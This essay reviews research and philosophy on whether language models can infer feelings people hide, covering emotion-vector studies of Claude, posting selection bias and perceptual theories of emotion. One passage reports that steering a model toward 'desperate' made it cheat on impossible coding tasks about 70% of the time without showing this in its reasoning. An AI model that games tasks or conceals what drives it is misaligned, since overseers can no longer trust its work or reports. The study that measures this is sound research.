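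The survey asked respondents for situations in which they had felt each of the seven emotions, so it can't show whether men are angry more often than women in ordinary life. But it is a good test of whether a person's sex biases predictions of what they felt, because when a woman and a man have each described an event that made them angry, her sex is a poor reason to predict that she was sad.

The prompts probably exaggerated the problem, though. One included the instruction to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", which is close to asking for a stereotype. A model that can produce a stereotype on request might not use it when estimating how an actual woman felt. The models are also old, and the comparison with self-reports covers just one of them. Even so, a model must have learned the stereotype somewhere, more likely from novels, advice columns and comments about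 "hysterical" women than from these survey answers. If women also hide their anger more often than men do, a model would learn the same thing from women's own posts.

### Whose emotional tone?

If models simply reproduced the emotions that people display, the mix of emotions in their writing should match that in some group's posts. He, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, tested this with 36 models and two collections of American tweets, one about COVID-19 and one about abortion rights. They classified the Twitter users as liberal or conservative by the news outlets they shared, and had each model write 2,000 short responses on each of many topics, such as mask mandates. A program then scored the users' tweets and the models' responses for 11 emotions.

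The researchers call the similarity of the two mixtures *affective alignment*. They calculate it as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each mixture with the average of the two. Take an invented case with only two emotions, in which 60% of a group's emotion is anger and 40% is joy, while the model's is 20% anger and 80% joy. The average is 40% anger and 60% joy. The divergence of each mixture from this average is

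- group: 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.6) = 0.12
- model: 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.6) = 0.13.

The distance, which is the square root of the mean of these two numbers, is about 0.35, so the alignment is about 0.65. He and colleagues also adjusted their mixtures so that confusing joy with love counted less than confusing joy with anger.

Nearly all the models were further from both political groups than the groups were from each other. On COVID-19, every model was closer to liberals, perhaps because liberals wrote more of the social media posts about it. On abortion, the models were not significantly closer to either side. Asking a model to write as a liberal or a conservative brought it closer to that group in many cases. On COVID-19, this worked for 8 of the 12 instruction-trained models, but the models remained misaligned and still leaned liberal.

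This result complicates the idea that models learn from the emotion people display, because the models didn't match that either. But the distance between liberal and conservative tweeters is a demanding standard, since both groups were reacting to the same news on the same platform, often to each other, whereas a model had only a topic and a request for a tweet. Data filters and training for politeness may also have moved the models' tone away from Twitter's. GPT-3.5 was further from the tweeters than some models without such training.

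So a model's default tone is weak evidence about which emotions it can predict. A model that writes calmly about mask mandates may still be able to predict who was furious about them. The study also scored tweets with a program trained on observers' labels, so it compared how angry the tweets look to observers rather than what their writers felt.

### Emotion words and moral verdicts

In experiments from April 2026, Saim and Jiang tested how emotional wording affects the moral judgments of more recent models. Their main test used 4,678 situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all involving conduct that people disagree about. Each situation appeared in its original form, with a positive emotion added (such as "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet"), and with a negative emotion added. The table shows how far the added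 emotions moved the average acceptability ratings, on a seven-point scale, given by the seven models and by four people who rated 100 of the situations.

| Rater | Change with a positive emotion | Change with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
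| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Saim and Jiang see a gap between models and people, who on average became slightly more lenient whether the emotion was positive or negative. The gap is clear for the smallest models but doubtful for the strongest, because there were only four people and they differed a lot. With a negative emotion, the change in each person's average rating ranged from −0.26 to +0.85. A 95% confidence interval for people in general would run from about −0.5 to +1.0 for negative emotions and from −0.2 to +0.6 for positive ones, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash are inside both. The people also rated all three versions of each situation, while the models rated each version separately, so some people may have noticed that only the emotion had changed and tried to be consistent.

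A second test by Saim and Jiang gives stronger evidence. It used groups of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two not. For instance, a woman says she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary or her birthday (reasonable), or because his brother has died or she cheated on him (unreasonable). Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four claims, which shouldn't change which ones are better. In 20% of the groups, adding a negative emotion made Llama-3.1-8B rate the unreasonable claims higher on average than the reasonable ones. For GPT-5.1, this happened in 3% of the groups with negative emotions and 4% with positive ones.

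In the Reddit situations, an emotion's pleasantness didn't always predict its effect on the models' ratings. Remorse made models more lenient although it is unpleasant, and relief made them harsher although it is pleasant. A person who feels remorse about buying a dog from a breeder thinks worse of the purchase, but an onlooker may think better of the buyer. Relief can suggest to an onlooker that the narrator expected to get into trouble. In both cases, the models' ratings matched the onlooker's view, which was appropriate because Saim and Jiang had asked for a judge's verdict. To test whether models can also predict how remorse affects the person who feels it, researchers could ask them how wrong the narrator thinks the act was.

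## Can a model work back from expressions to feelings?

A model that had learned how people's expressions differ from their feelings could correct for the difference. For example, if it had learned that people on a tenants' forum always sound one point angrier than they are, it could subtract a point. Whether a model can learn such corrections depends on the kind of error and on whether anything people write reveals its size.

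### When more posts don't help

Let F be how strongly someone feels about an event and D how strongly they display it. Then

D = F + b + e,

where b is a bias shared by everyone who expresses a reaction to the event, and e is noise that differs independently from person to person and averages zero. Suppose that Marta's anger is 4 out of 6, that people who comment on evictions exaggerate by 1, and that she happens to choose a mild word that lowers her display by half a point. Then D = 4 + 1 − 0.5 = 4.5.

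Averaging many expressions reduces e but doesn't change b. If e has a standard deviation of 2 points, its average over n expressions has a standard deviation of 2/√n, which is 0.2 points for 100 expressions and 0.02 for 10,000.

If b is constant, it cancels out when we compare one day with another, which helps explain why text can track changes in a population's mood. It also cancels out when a model compares two events, provided that people exaggerate equally about both.

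Selection can be a more serious problem. If people are more likely to post when their display would be strong, those who post feel more on average than those who don't. The noise also no longer averages zero, because posts that happen to use stronger words are more likely to spread. Collecting more posts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct either bias.

In this invented example, 1,000 people hear about each of two acts. Everyone who posts shows one point more anger than they feel, up to the scale's maximum of 6.

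| Act | Anger felt | People | Share who post | Posts | Anger displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 700 | 1% | 7 | 2 |
| A | 3 | 250 | 4% | 10 | 4 |
| A | 6 | 50 | 20% | 10 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 900 | 0% | 0 | none |
| B | 6 | 100 | 20% | 20 | 6 |

The mean anger about act A is (700 × 1 + 250 × 3 + 50 × 6) / 1,000 = 1.75, but the 27 posts average (7 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 6) / 27 = 4.22. For act B, the mean anger is 0.6 and the posts average 6. People were nearly three times as angry about A, but anyone who read only the posts would conclude that B had made people angrier. With a million people per act, there would be 27,000 posts about A and 20,000 about B, but the averages would not change.

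Correcting the exaggeration wouldn't restore the order. The people who posted about A felt 3.59 on average, so selection accounts for 1.84 points of the error and exaggeration for 0.63. For B, selection accounts for all 5.4 points of the error, because people who feel 6 have no room to exaggerate.

The mean is only one way to summarise how people reacted. An act that enrages a tenth of people may well be worse than one that mildly annoys most of them. But a model can't tell from the posts about B that only a tenth of people were enraged.

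### What it would take to correct the record

A researcher who knew the posting rates could undo the selection by weighting the posts. Each person who posts stands for 100 people if the posting rate is 1%, 25 if it is 4%, and 5 if it is 20%. The posts about A then represent 7 × 100 + 10 × 25 + 10 × 5 = 1,000 people in the right proportions, and subtracting the exaggeration gives the correct mean of 1.75.

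This doesn't work for B. The 20 posts represent 100 furious people, but no weight can recover the other 900, who wrote nothing. The researcher would have to know how many people had heard about the act and then guess what the silent ones felt. They may have felt nothing, or been too tired or ashamed to write.

A model can't work out b from posts alone either. If everyone feels 3 and exaggerates by 1, they write the same things as people who feel 4 and don't exaggerate. To tell these cases apart, the model needs other evidence about what people feel.

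A small survey could provide it. Suppose a researcher asked 100 randomly chosen people about each act and they answered honestly. The standard errors of the two averages would be about 0.13 and 0.18 points, so the true difference of 1.15 points would be about five times the standard error of the estimated difference. These 200 answers would almost always rank the acts correctly, even though the posts of a million people would rank them wrongly. Surveys have biases too, but they can reach people who never post.

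### Writing that reveals hidden feelings

Surveys don't cover every kind of event, but models learn from some text in which people describe feelings that they or others hid.

Diaries are an obvious example. Suppose Marta's comment displays an anger of 5 and her diary entry from the same evening displays 3. Her feeling is the same both times, so, ignoring noise, the difference of 2 is the comment's bias minus the diary's. She exaggerated by 2 in the comment only if her diary is accurate. If she played down her anger by 1 in the diary, she exaggerated by only 1 in the comment. Diaries are also selective, since few people keep them, fewer publish them, and people may write in them mostly on bad days.

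An anonymous confession can describe both what someone felt and what they showed, as when someone writes that they congratulated their sister on her engagement and then cried with envy in the car. Anonymous writers have much less reason to hide envy or shame, but they still have reason to exaggerate on a forum where dramatic stories get votes. Confessions are still useful because their writers have different motives from diarists. If confessions and diaries both suggest that people hide envy at engagements, the agreement is less likely to come from a shared motive to distort the story.

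Fiction contains far more detail. A novelist can put a character's thoughts next to her words, and show who is in the room and why she hides her feelings from them. Enough novels will give a model thousands of examples of what people hide, from whom and how. The weakness is that the author invented both the feeling and the display.

People also accuse each other of hypocrisy, for instance by saying that a politician only cares about homelessness when a camera is nearby. These accusations can teach a model when people expect others to fake a feeling. They are weak evidence of how often people actually fake one, because the accuser usually dislikes the accused and can't see what the accused feels.

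All four kinds of writing have a selection problem of their own, because they cover only feelings that somebody eventually revealed or imagined. If Marta never tells anyone about her shame, no text will connect it with her comment. The feelings that people never reveal may be more shameful than the ones they confess, or they may be duller.

### Taking the audience into account

Knowing who was watching can change what feeling we infer from an expression. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) gives the example of a sad student who forces a smile because a rival is present. It notes that people can suppress or amplify a display of emotion, replace it with another, or fake one.

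*The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) treats this kind of inference as a problem in probability, with the example of someone who smiles after losing a wallet. Suppose that only 5% of people who lose a wallet are happy about it and that happy people smile 80% of the time. Suppose also that unhappy people smile 5% of the time when they are alone and 30% of the time in front of colleagues. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who smiles is happy is then

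- alone: 0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 46%
- in front of colleagues: 0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 12%.

The same smile is much weaker evidence of happiness when colleagues are watching. But the calculation requires knowing how often unhappy people smile in company, which is as hard to learn from smiles alone as b is from posts.

Researchers often fit such models to observers' judgments of what a person feels, so the models predict those judgments rather than the feelings themselves. *Knowledge-based Emotion Recognition using Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges this limit in its own method, which combines a person's facial expression with the outcome of a social game. It also cites psychological research suggesting that observers who know the context come closer to people's own reports than observers who see only the expression, so context probably helps.

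### Tests of hidden emotion

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models from 2025 on two sets of 60 items. In one set, a narrator expressed an emotion openly. In the other, a speaker's last remark in a dialogue didn't match the emotion behind it. The models chose from a list of 62 emotions, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the experts' label. Each item was in both English and Chinese.

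| Percentage correct | Open, English | Hidden, English | Open, Chinese | Hidden, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.3 | 31.9 | 66.9 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7 | 38.3 | 67.3 | 57.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.2 | 33.3 | 67.0 | 48.2 |
| Average of all nine | 51.4 | 29.2 | 60.3 | 47.4 |

Every model did worse on hidden emotions in both languages. The drop was larger in English. Lv and colleagues relate this to cultural differences in how directly people express emotion, but translation may be a simpler explanation. The researchers chose the list of emotions partly for its relevance to Chinese, and some of the English is awkward. In one item, a wife who has caught her husband deleting messages to an ex-girlfriend asks whether he wants her "to avoid it".

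The low scores also reflect strict marking. In another item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the junior colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models chose grievance, while the experts chose aversion or dissatisfaction. A person in that position could easily feel all three.

The wife in the first example is being sarcastic and presumably wants her husband to notice her anger, so she isn't hiding it either. Items like this test whether a model understands implied emotion, which is useful but easier than detecting a feeling that someone is trying to hide. Because the people are invented, the experts' labels are the only standard and can't be checked against anyone's own report.

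In *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict*, Wang and Zhou (2026) propose a benchmark that would separately label displayed emotion, internal emotion and the conditions for concealment. They point out that a mismatch between someone's words, voice and face doesn't prove concealment, since the person may have mixed feelings or an unusual way of expressing them. A model that treated every mismatch as concealment would detect it where there is none. The proposal has no results yet, and its value will depend on who supplies the labels for internal emotion.

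### Emotion vectors in Claude

A model's answers don't show whether or how it represents a hidden feeling internally. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same study that found a layout of emotions resembling human ratings. For each of the 171 emotions, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics without naming the emotion. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over each emotion's 1,200 stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result is an *emotion vector*, a direction in that activity that goes with the emotion. They also removed patterns that varied in emotionless dialogues, since those were unlikely to be about emotion.

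The vectors respond to what a text means as well as to its words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active. The user expressed no fear and apparently felt none, so the vector was responding to the danger. An active vector therefore doesn't always mean the model attributes the emotion to the writer.

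Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They listed 64 activities, from explaining science to defrauding elderly people, and asked the model to choose between every pair. They turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Then they repeated the test with *steering*, which means they added a vector to the model's internal activations while it read about some of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" one.

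This is good evidence that the vectors can cause changes in preference, but the steering was strong. When the researchers asked the model to describe an activity at the same steering strength, it sometimes got the activity wrong. With the "blissful" vector added, it described defrauding elderly people as a way to brighten someone's day. Some of the change in preference may therefore come from the model misreading the options. Even a concept that does affect a model's choices can be inaccurate about people.

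The model also distinguishes between the emotions of the two speakers in a conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues had it write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, giving each speaker a random emotion. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly the same whether the person or the assistant was speaking, but they were almost unrelated to the vectors for the other speaker's emotion. Dialogues between two people with ordinary labels gave the same result.

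The vectors for the other speaker's emotion also seem to include a suitable reaction to it. The vector for an angry other speaker was most similar to the current speaker's vectors for "sorry" and "guilty", and steering with it made the model apologise in reply to a simple greeting. If Marta were typing to an angry landlord, a model with these representations could represent his anger separately from hers and predict that she might sound apologetic. It has some of what it needs to account for an audience, although the dialogues made both speakers' emotions obvious.

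### Feelings that a speaker doesn't show

The main vectors track whichever emotion matters most for the next few words, rather than continuously recording how a character feels. This suits a system that predicts text, but it means a hidden feeling may leave little trace while the character talks about something else.

Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a more lasting representation. They wrote scenarios that first described a character's emotional state and then showed the character in conversation, expressing the emotion, hiding it or discussing an unrelated, neutral topic. They then trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's internal activity while the character was speaking. With 15 emotions to choose from, random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. The classifier was right 71% of the time when characters expressed the emotion naturally, 76% when they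 hid it and 39% when they discussed a neutral topic.

The researchers were reluctant to trust the 76% result. When they applied the classifier to ordinary documents, it responded weakly, and the passages with the strongest responses had little to do with emotion. The classifier had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. The task was also easier than real life because each scenario began by describing the character's emotional state, so the model only had to retain that information rather than infer it.

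The researchers found a clearer result when they studied concealment directly. They generated dialogues for 210 combinations of a real and a displayed emotion. In one dialogue, a man who has just missed a promotion is desperate about his medical bills but calmly praises the colleague who got the job. The vectors for the real emotions responded when a situation implied an emotion that the speaker didn't show. For example, the anger vector responded when people said they weren't angry in circumstances where they might well be. The researchers call these "emotion deflection" vectors.

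Steering showed how the deflection vectors differ from the ordinary ones. When a character whose grandmother had died was asked whether he needed help, the unsteered model had him say that he felt lost without her. When the researchers added the deflection vector for sadness, he replied, "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." When they instead subtracted the ordinary sadness vector, he said he was excited. The model represents hiding sadness differently from not being sad, a distinction needed to infer feelings from expressions.

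The deflection vectors for positive emotions were hard to interpret, perhaps because people seldom hide joy. The anger deflection vector was active when the model replied calmly to a dissatisfied user, as expected. But the deflection vectors were also active on some very positive messages, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

A model's own text can also fail to show what is influencing it. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the model cheated about 70% of the time when strongly steered towards "desperate" and about 5% of the time when steered equally strongly away from it. In one example of cheating, the model's reasoning showed no sign of desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training models not to express emotion may teach them to conceal these internal states without removing them.

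Post-training changed which emotion vectors were active just before the assistant's replies. Vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" became more active, while "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" became less active. The shifts were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (a correlation of 0.90), so post-training seems to have changed the assistant's general tone. The comparison used the same vectors before and after post-training, assuming that their meaning hadn't changed. If that assumption is right, the model learned about emotion mostly during pretraining.

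### Concepts or emotions?

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on people who are influenced by emotions. They don't claim that it feels anything. The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross still think the term goes too far. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), they argue that emotions have two main functions, which are to interpret a situation in light of a person's concerns and to reorganise how the person thinks and acts. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to flee, and these changes last for a while.

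Their first objection is that the vectors are too consistent. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, and brain-imaging studies haven't found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion. So a single "fear" vector that works across many contexts looks to them more like a representation of what the word "fear" means. But the method partly guarantees this consistency, because averaging 1,200 stories produces one vector for each emotion however much the stories vary.

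Goldenberg and Gross also object that an active vector changes what the model writes without reorganising how it processes information. They say the model's attention doesn't narrow and its decisions don't speed up. This is a reasonable inference from the model's fixed structure, but the Anthropic experiments didn't measure whether steering changes which parts of a text the model relies on. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept that a model had emotions if researchers found sustained changes of this kind across several of its systems. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly concludes that the best current evidence is for emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

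These objections matter much less to whether a model can infer human feelings. A doctor can recognise a migraine without having one, and a model needs a good concept of fear to recognise fear in others. The point about individual differences still applies. A model can't infer from a general concept of fear alone that Marta in particular is frightened, because that depends on her lease.

The vectors may also partly represent situations, as the title of *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) suggests. The story design reduces this risk somewhat, since the model wrote about every topic for every emotion, but the model could still add events to suit the emotion. One story for "desperate" has a bounced rent check, a disconnected phone and a trip to the pawn shop. A vector based on such stories could respond to being broke as much as to being desperate.

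### Real feelings or written ones?

Other researchers have repeated parts of the study with different models. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) had Claude write 205,200 new stories and recorded how a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had only been pretrained processed them. The main axis of its emotion representations correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.72, close to Claude's 0.81, so a model doesn't need training as an assistant to develop this structure. Even Gemma's initial representations of single words, before it had processed any context, correlated with the ratings at 0.48.

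Hollowell says these results are about emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction, and judged that 298 of 300 stories checked clearly conveyed the intended emotion, though none named it. In the stories Sofroniew and colleagues published, nervous people wipe their sweaty palms and angry people break things. Vectors based on these stories come from unusually readable emotions, whereas people who post about their lives often leave some of their feelings out entirely.

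The result also depends on which model writes the stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on stories written by each. The main axis matched human ratings of valence well in every combination, with peak correlations of 0.72 to 0.83. For activation, or how stirred up people are, the peaks were 0.41 and 0.45 with Gemma's stories but only 0.21 and 0.17 with Apertus's, so both models appeared to grasp activation better when tested on Gemma's stories. With only nine stories per emotion, chance may have contributed to the difference.

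The research so far shows that models represent how writers depict emotions, including how they depict people hiding them. If those depictions are accurate, the models have also learned about real people. Novelists can draw on their own feelings, and readers tend to notice when a character's reaction seems unrealistic. If people who miss a promotion often do praise their rival while worrying about money, a model that learned this from fiction has learned something true about how people behave.

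Fiction writers leave clues to their characters' hidden feelings, because readers can't detect a secret grief that never shows in a character's thoughts, her gestures or the plot. Real people who hide their feelings try not to leave clues. A model trained on fiction may therefore predict more clues than real people leave, and treat a lack of clues as evidence that no feeling is hidden.

Researchers could test this with posts like those Bagdon and colleagues collected, whose writers separately reported what they had felt and what they had expressed. A model would read each post and predict which emotions the writer had felt but left out. To show that it used information in the post, it would have to do better than a rule that always names the emotion people most often hide after that kind of event. Researchers could then tell the model who was going to read the post and see whether its predictions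 improved. They could also check whether, for example, its deflection vector for shame was more active on posts by writers who reported hiding shame. None of the studies of emotion vectors compared a model's representation of a hidden emotion with a report from the person hiding it.

Even a perfect model could not infer some feelings. Marta would have written the same three sentences about the landlord if she had not been ashamed. At most, a model could learn how often people who write such comments are also ashamed of something, and only if enough of them had told someone.

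## If emotions perceive value, what does the gap take away?

In a dataset with no gap between expressed and felt emotion, everyone who heard about the eviction would have recorded exactly what they felt, including those who closed the page. Marta's entry would mention her fear and her shame. What a model could learn about good and bad from these entries depends on what people learn from their emotions.

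### How an emotion could be a perception

Defenders of the perceptual theory argue mainly by analogy, and don't claim that people have a sense organ for value. Tappolet (2016) works out the analogy in detail in *Emotion and Perception*. Seeing a field of poppies and fearing a dog are both conscious experiences that people can't simply choose to have, and both are usually responses to something in the world. Both can also be mistaken. Fear of a dog is correct only if the dog is fearsome. The strength of fear can be wrong too, since intense fear may suit a furious bull but not a mildly irritated cow.

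Like sight, emotions can also persist against better judgment. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. *Seeing What to Do* (Döring, 2007) compares this with the case of Fiona, who has studied frogs carefully, knows they are harmless and still sees them as dangerous. She would be contradicting herself if her fear were a belief, but if it is more like a perception, she is in the same position as someone looking at the two lines. Sometimes the emotion is right and the judgment is wrong. In Tappolet's example, a person feels afraid on a street at night and wrongly decides there is nothing to fear.

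Roberts (2013) applies a similar theory to moral life. According to Cohen's review, *Roberts, EMOTIONS IN THE MORAL LIFE* (2014), Roberts accepts that people can reach a belief about value without emotion. But the emotion can make the belief better justified and better understood, and can acquaint the person more closely with what is at stake. How far people should trust their emotions depends on how good their emotional character is.

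Tappolet accepts that emotions depend on mood, plans and upbringing far more than sight does. Even young rhesus monkeys, which seem to have an innate disposition to fear snakes, develop the fear only after they see other monkeys show it. Like these monkeys, language models learn about danger from others' displays, but the monkeys also come to feel afraid.

### Why people ask for reasons

The philosopher Michael Brady made the best-known objection to the theory in his book *Emotional Insight*, and summarised it on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2016). A driver who sees a car in the outside lane normally needs no further reason to believe it is there, but a walker who is afraid of a bull keeps watching it to find out whether it is dangerous. Brady thinks that emotions hold people's attention so that they look for further evidence. He also thinks an emotion is never a sufficient reason by itself,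 so "I admire her" is a poor answer to someone who asks why Sarah is admirable.

Brady does allow that an emotion can temporarily stand in for a reason. Monteleone's review of *Emotional Insight* gives the example of a lion. Someone frightened of it may reasonably act on the fear, but once she has noticed its claws and teeth, her fear gives her no extra reason to think it dangerous.

Tappolet replies that people also cite evidence when they disagree about what they see, for example by pointing out of the window in an argument about rain. A thing's value always depends on its other features. A dog is fearsome because of its teeth and temper, so it makes sense to ask which features justify the fear. Tappolet thinks this question arises from the nature of value, not from a defect in emotions. Tappolet also doubts that Brady's account of attention covers every emotion, since a bored person's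 attention drifts and a disgusted person often looks away.

This defends the modest claim that an emotion gives some initial support to a belief about value. It works less well against the lion example, because the support still seems redundant once the person knows about the claws and teeth.

The dispute affects what a model can learn from Marta's comment, which expresses anger but also gives a reason: "She could barely stand up and he changed the locks." If Brady is right, the reason contains most of the useful information about the wrong, and it would be just as useful if Marta had felt nothing. If Tappolet is right, her anger is some evidence too, particularly where nobody has yet worked out what makes an act wrong.

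Feelings also influence which reasons people find. Monteleone describes a dangerous driver who gets angry at being honked at and tries to shift the blame. Angry people are more likely to notice evidence of wrongdoing than evidence against it, so their comments will give one-sided reasons. Someone who is faking outrage has little motive to investigate and can repeat what others have said. Felt anger is therefore probably the better source of new reasons, though a biased one.

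### Three things a model might inherit

People who say that models inherit emotional perception of value could mean that a model experiences value, that it has reliable information about value, or that it can judge new cases. The gap between expressed and felt emotion affects each of these differently.

Döring illustrates the experience of value with two friends watching a man whose irritating behaviour is so over the top that one of them finds it funny, though the other doesn't. The amused friend can point out what makes it funny, but no list of features will prove that it is. The other friend might work out that the behaviour is probably amusing, by calculating probabilities or recognising a pattern. Döring says that this friend still lacks the experience and so, strictly speaking, can't judge the behaviour to be amusing.

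A model trained on a perfect record of human feelings would be in the same position. More honest entries would improve its guesses about what people find funny but wouldn't make it amused.

*Functional Emotion Without Character*, a philosophical paper from September 2026, supports this with a different argument. It accepts that a model trained on human text may inherit the relations among fear, anger and shame without having emotions of its own. It argues that an emotion can belong to an artificial agent only if something is at stake for the agent, meaning that the agent's state affects its ability to keep operating. A robot's battery running down is an example, because the robot can't ignore a flat battery the way a model can ignore or contradict a sentence about one. The agent would also need a continuous history and a model of itself to have a lasting emotional character. More accurate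 emotion labels would supply none of these, and the paper leaves open whether a system that had them all would feel anything.

So the gap can't deprive a model of the experience of value, because a record without the gap wouldn't provide it either.

Döring's example doesn't rule out information about value, even if nobody can judge what is amusing without being amused, because "probably amusing" is already useful information. Döring adds that some values are easier to infer than others. Anyone can work out that a gorilla is dangerous if its cage is open. The eviction seems closer to the gorilla than to the joke. The landlord locked the tenant out of her home while she was recovering from surgery, and a reader who isn't angry can infer from these facts that he wronged her. The gap can damage a model's information about value and its ability to judge new cases.

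### A teacher who doesn't believe the lesson

Insincere words can still pass on knowledge. Fraser's review of *Learning from Words* describes an example by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Stella teaches nine- and ten-year-olds. Her religious faith leads her to believe evolution is false, but she recognises that the evidence for it is overwhelming and thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports. After some research, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her.

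Lackey argues that the children now know this, although their teacher doesn't. She thinks learning from a speaker depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable, as Stella's are. The more common view is that listeners learn from a speaker's beliefs, and that words only express those beliefs.

Outrage could work the same way. Suppose that Paul feels nothing about evictions, but posts furious comments about bad landlords because his followers enjoy them. He checks each story carefully, because a false accusation would embarrass him. If 20% of the landlords he reads about have done something wrong, and he condemns 60% of those and 5% of the others, the probability that a landlord he condemns has done wrong is

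0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%.

Paul's feelings don't appear in this calculation. Someone who is sincerely furious but careless might condemn 60% of the guilty landlords and 30% of the innocent ones. The probability that a landlord they condemn is guilty would then fall to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24) = 33%. A model would learn more from Paul about which landlords had done wrong.

Fraser objects that Stella is irrational because she refuses to believe what she admits the best evidence supports. If her pupils found out, they would have reason to doubt her, and their ignorance doesn't make her reliable. This is a fair worry about Stella's other lessons, but it matters less for what a model could learn from Paul, because we can measure his accuracy without knowing his motives.

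Other philosophers think the first speaker in a chain must know what later speakers pass on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that Stella's case meets this condition, because the biologists who wrote her books presumably knew that humans evolved. Lackey and others have also argued against this condition.

For outrage, the matching condition would be that somebody originally recognised the wrong. Paul's case could meet it if his followers really are angry about bad landlords and he has learned from them what to condemn. A community in which everyone condemns an act only because they think the others do would not meet it, because its members could all condemn the act without anyone ever having seen anything wrong with it.

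Lackey also thinks listeners need good reasons to believe what they hear. Stella's pupils have some, since they are in a school and teachers are usually right about such things. A model trained on anonymous comments has much less evidence of which ones are reliable, because Paul's comments may look exactly like the careless person's.

There is also no agreed list of real wrongs to check the comments against. *Functional Emotion Without Character* argues that representations of emotion can't be accurate in the way beliefs can, only appropriate by a standard that someone has to supply. Defenders of the perceptual theory would disagree, because they think fear is correct if its object is dangerous. A model's representation of Marta as angry can also be plainly right or wrong about Marta. But the paper has a point in practice, since developers who wanted to test whether the anger in their data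 is directed at real wrongs would first have to decide for themselves what is wrong.

### When the audience chooses the target

Stella teaches what the evidence supports. If she taught whatever the parents wanted to hear, her pupils would learn the truth about evolution only if their parents happened to favour it. Outrage is similarly unreliable when people condemn whatever their audience wants them to, so the analogy with Stella fails in those cases.

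It can also fail partly. Suppose people on a tenants' forum enjoy attacks on landlords and dislike attacks on fellow tenants. They discuss equal numbers of acts by landlords and tenants, and 20% of each group's acts are wrong. The first two columns of figures are invented, and the others follow from them.

| Whose act | Wrong acts condemned | Innocent acts condemned | Chance that a condemned act is wrong | Chance that an uncondemned act is wrong |
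|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord's | 90% | 45% | 33% | 4% |
| Tenant's | 15% | 1% | 79% | 18% |

When people on this forum condemn a tenant, they are usually right, because they need a good reason to attack one of their own. Their silence about a tenant is almost no evidence of innocence, since it lowers the chance that the tenant did wrong only from 20% to 18%. Their silence is more informative when the person is a landlord, but their condemnation is then only weak evidence of wrongdoing.

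A model could correct for this if it had learned how the forum's users treat each group. If it only counted condemnations, it would find them 14 times as common for landlords' acts as for tenants', even though both groups behaved equally badly. If people condemned landlords at the same rate regardless of what the landlords had done, a condemned landlord would be no more likely than any other to have done wrong.

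What matters is how much the condemnation on the forum depends on the act. The sincerity of the comments makes no difference here either. People may really feel the anger they express, because an audience can influence feelings as well as words.

Unlike Stella's lesson, outrage also varies in strength, and on Tappolet's account its strength should match how serious the wrong is. If Paul's followers reward strong language, he may call both a late repair and a lock-out "disgusting". Readers could then rely on his comments to identify real wrongs, but could hardly tell from them which wrongs were worse.

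### Funny, but wrong to laugh

Suppose a guest at a funeral whispers a clever, cruel joke about the dead man. It would be wrong to laugh in front of the widow, but the joke may still be funny. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue that people often confuse whether an emotion fits its object with whether it is morally acceptable to feel or show it. The fallacy is to conclude that amusement doesn't fit the joke because it would be wrong to be amused. Similarly, a friend's success may be enviable even if it is mean to envy her.

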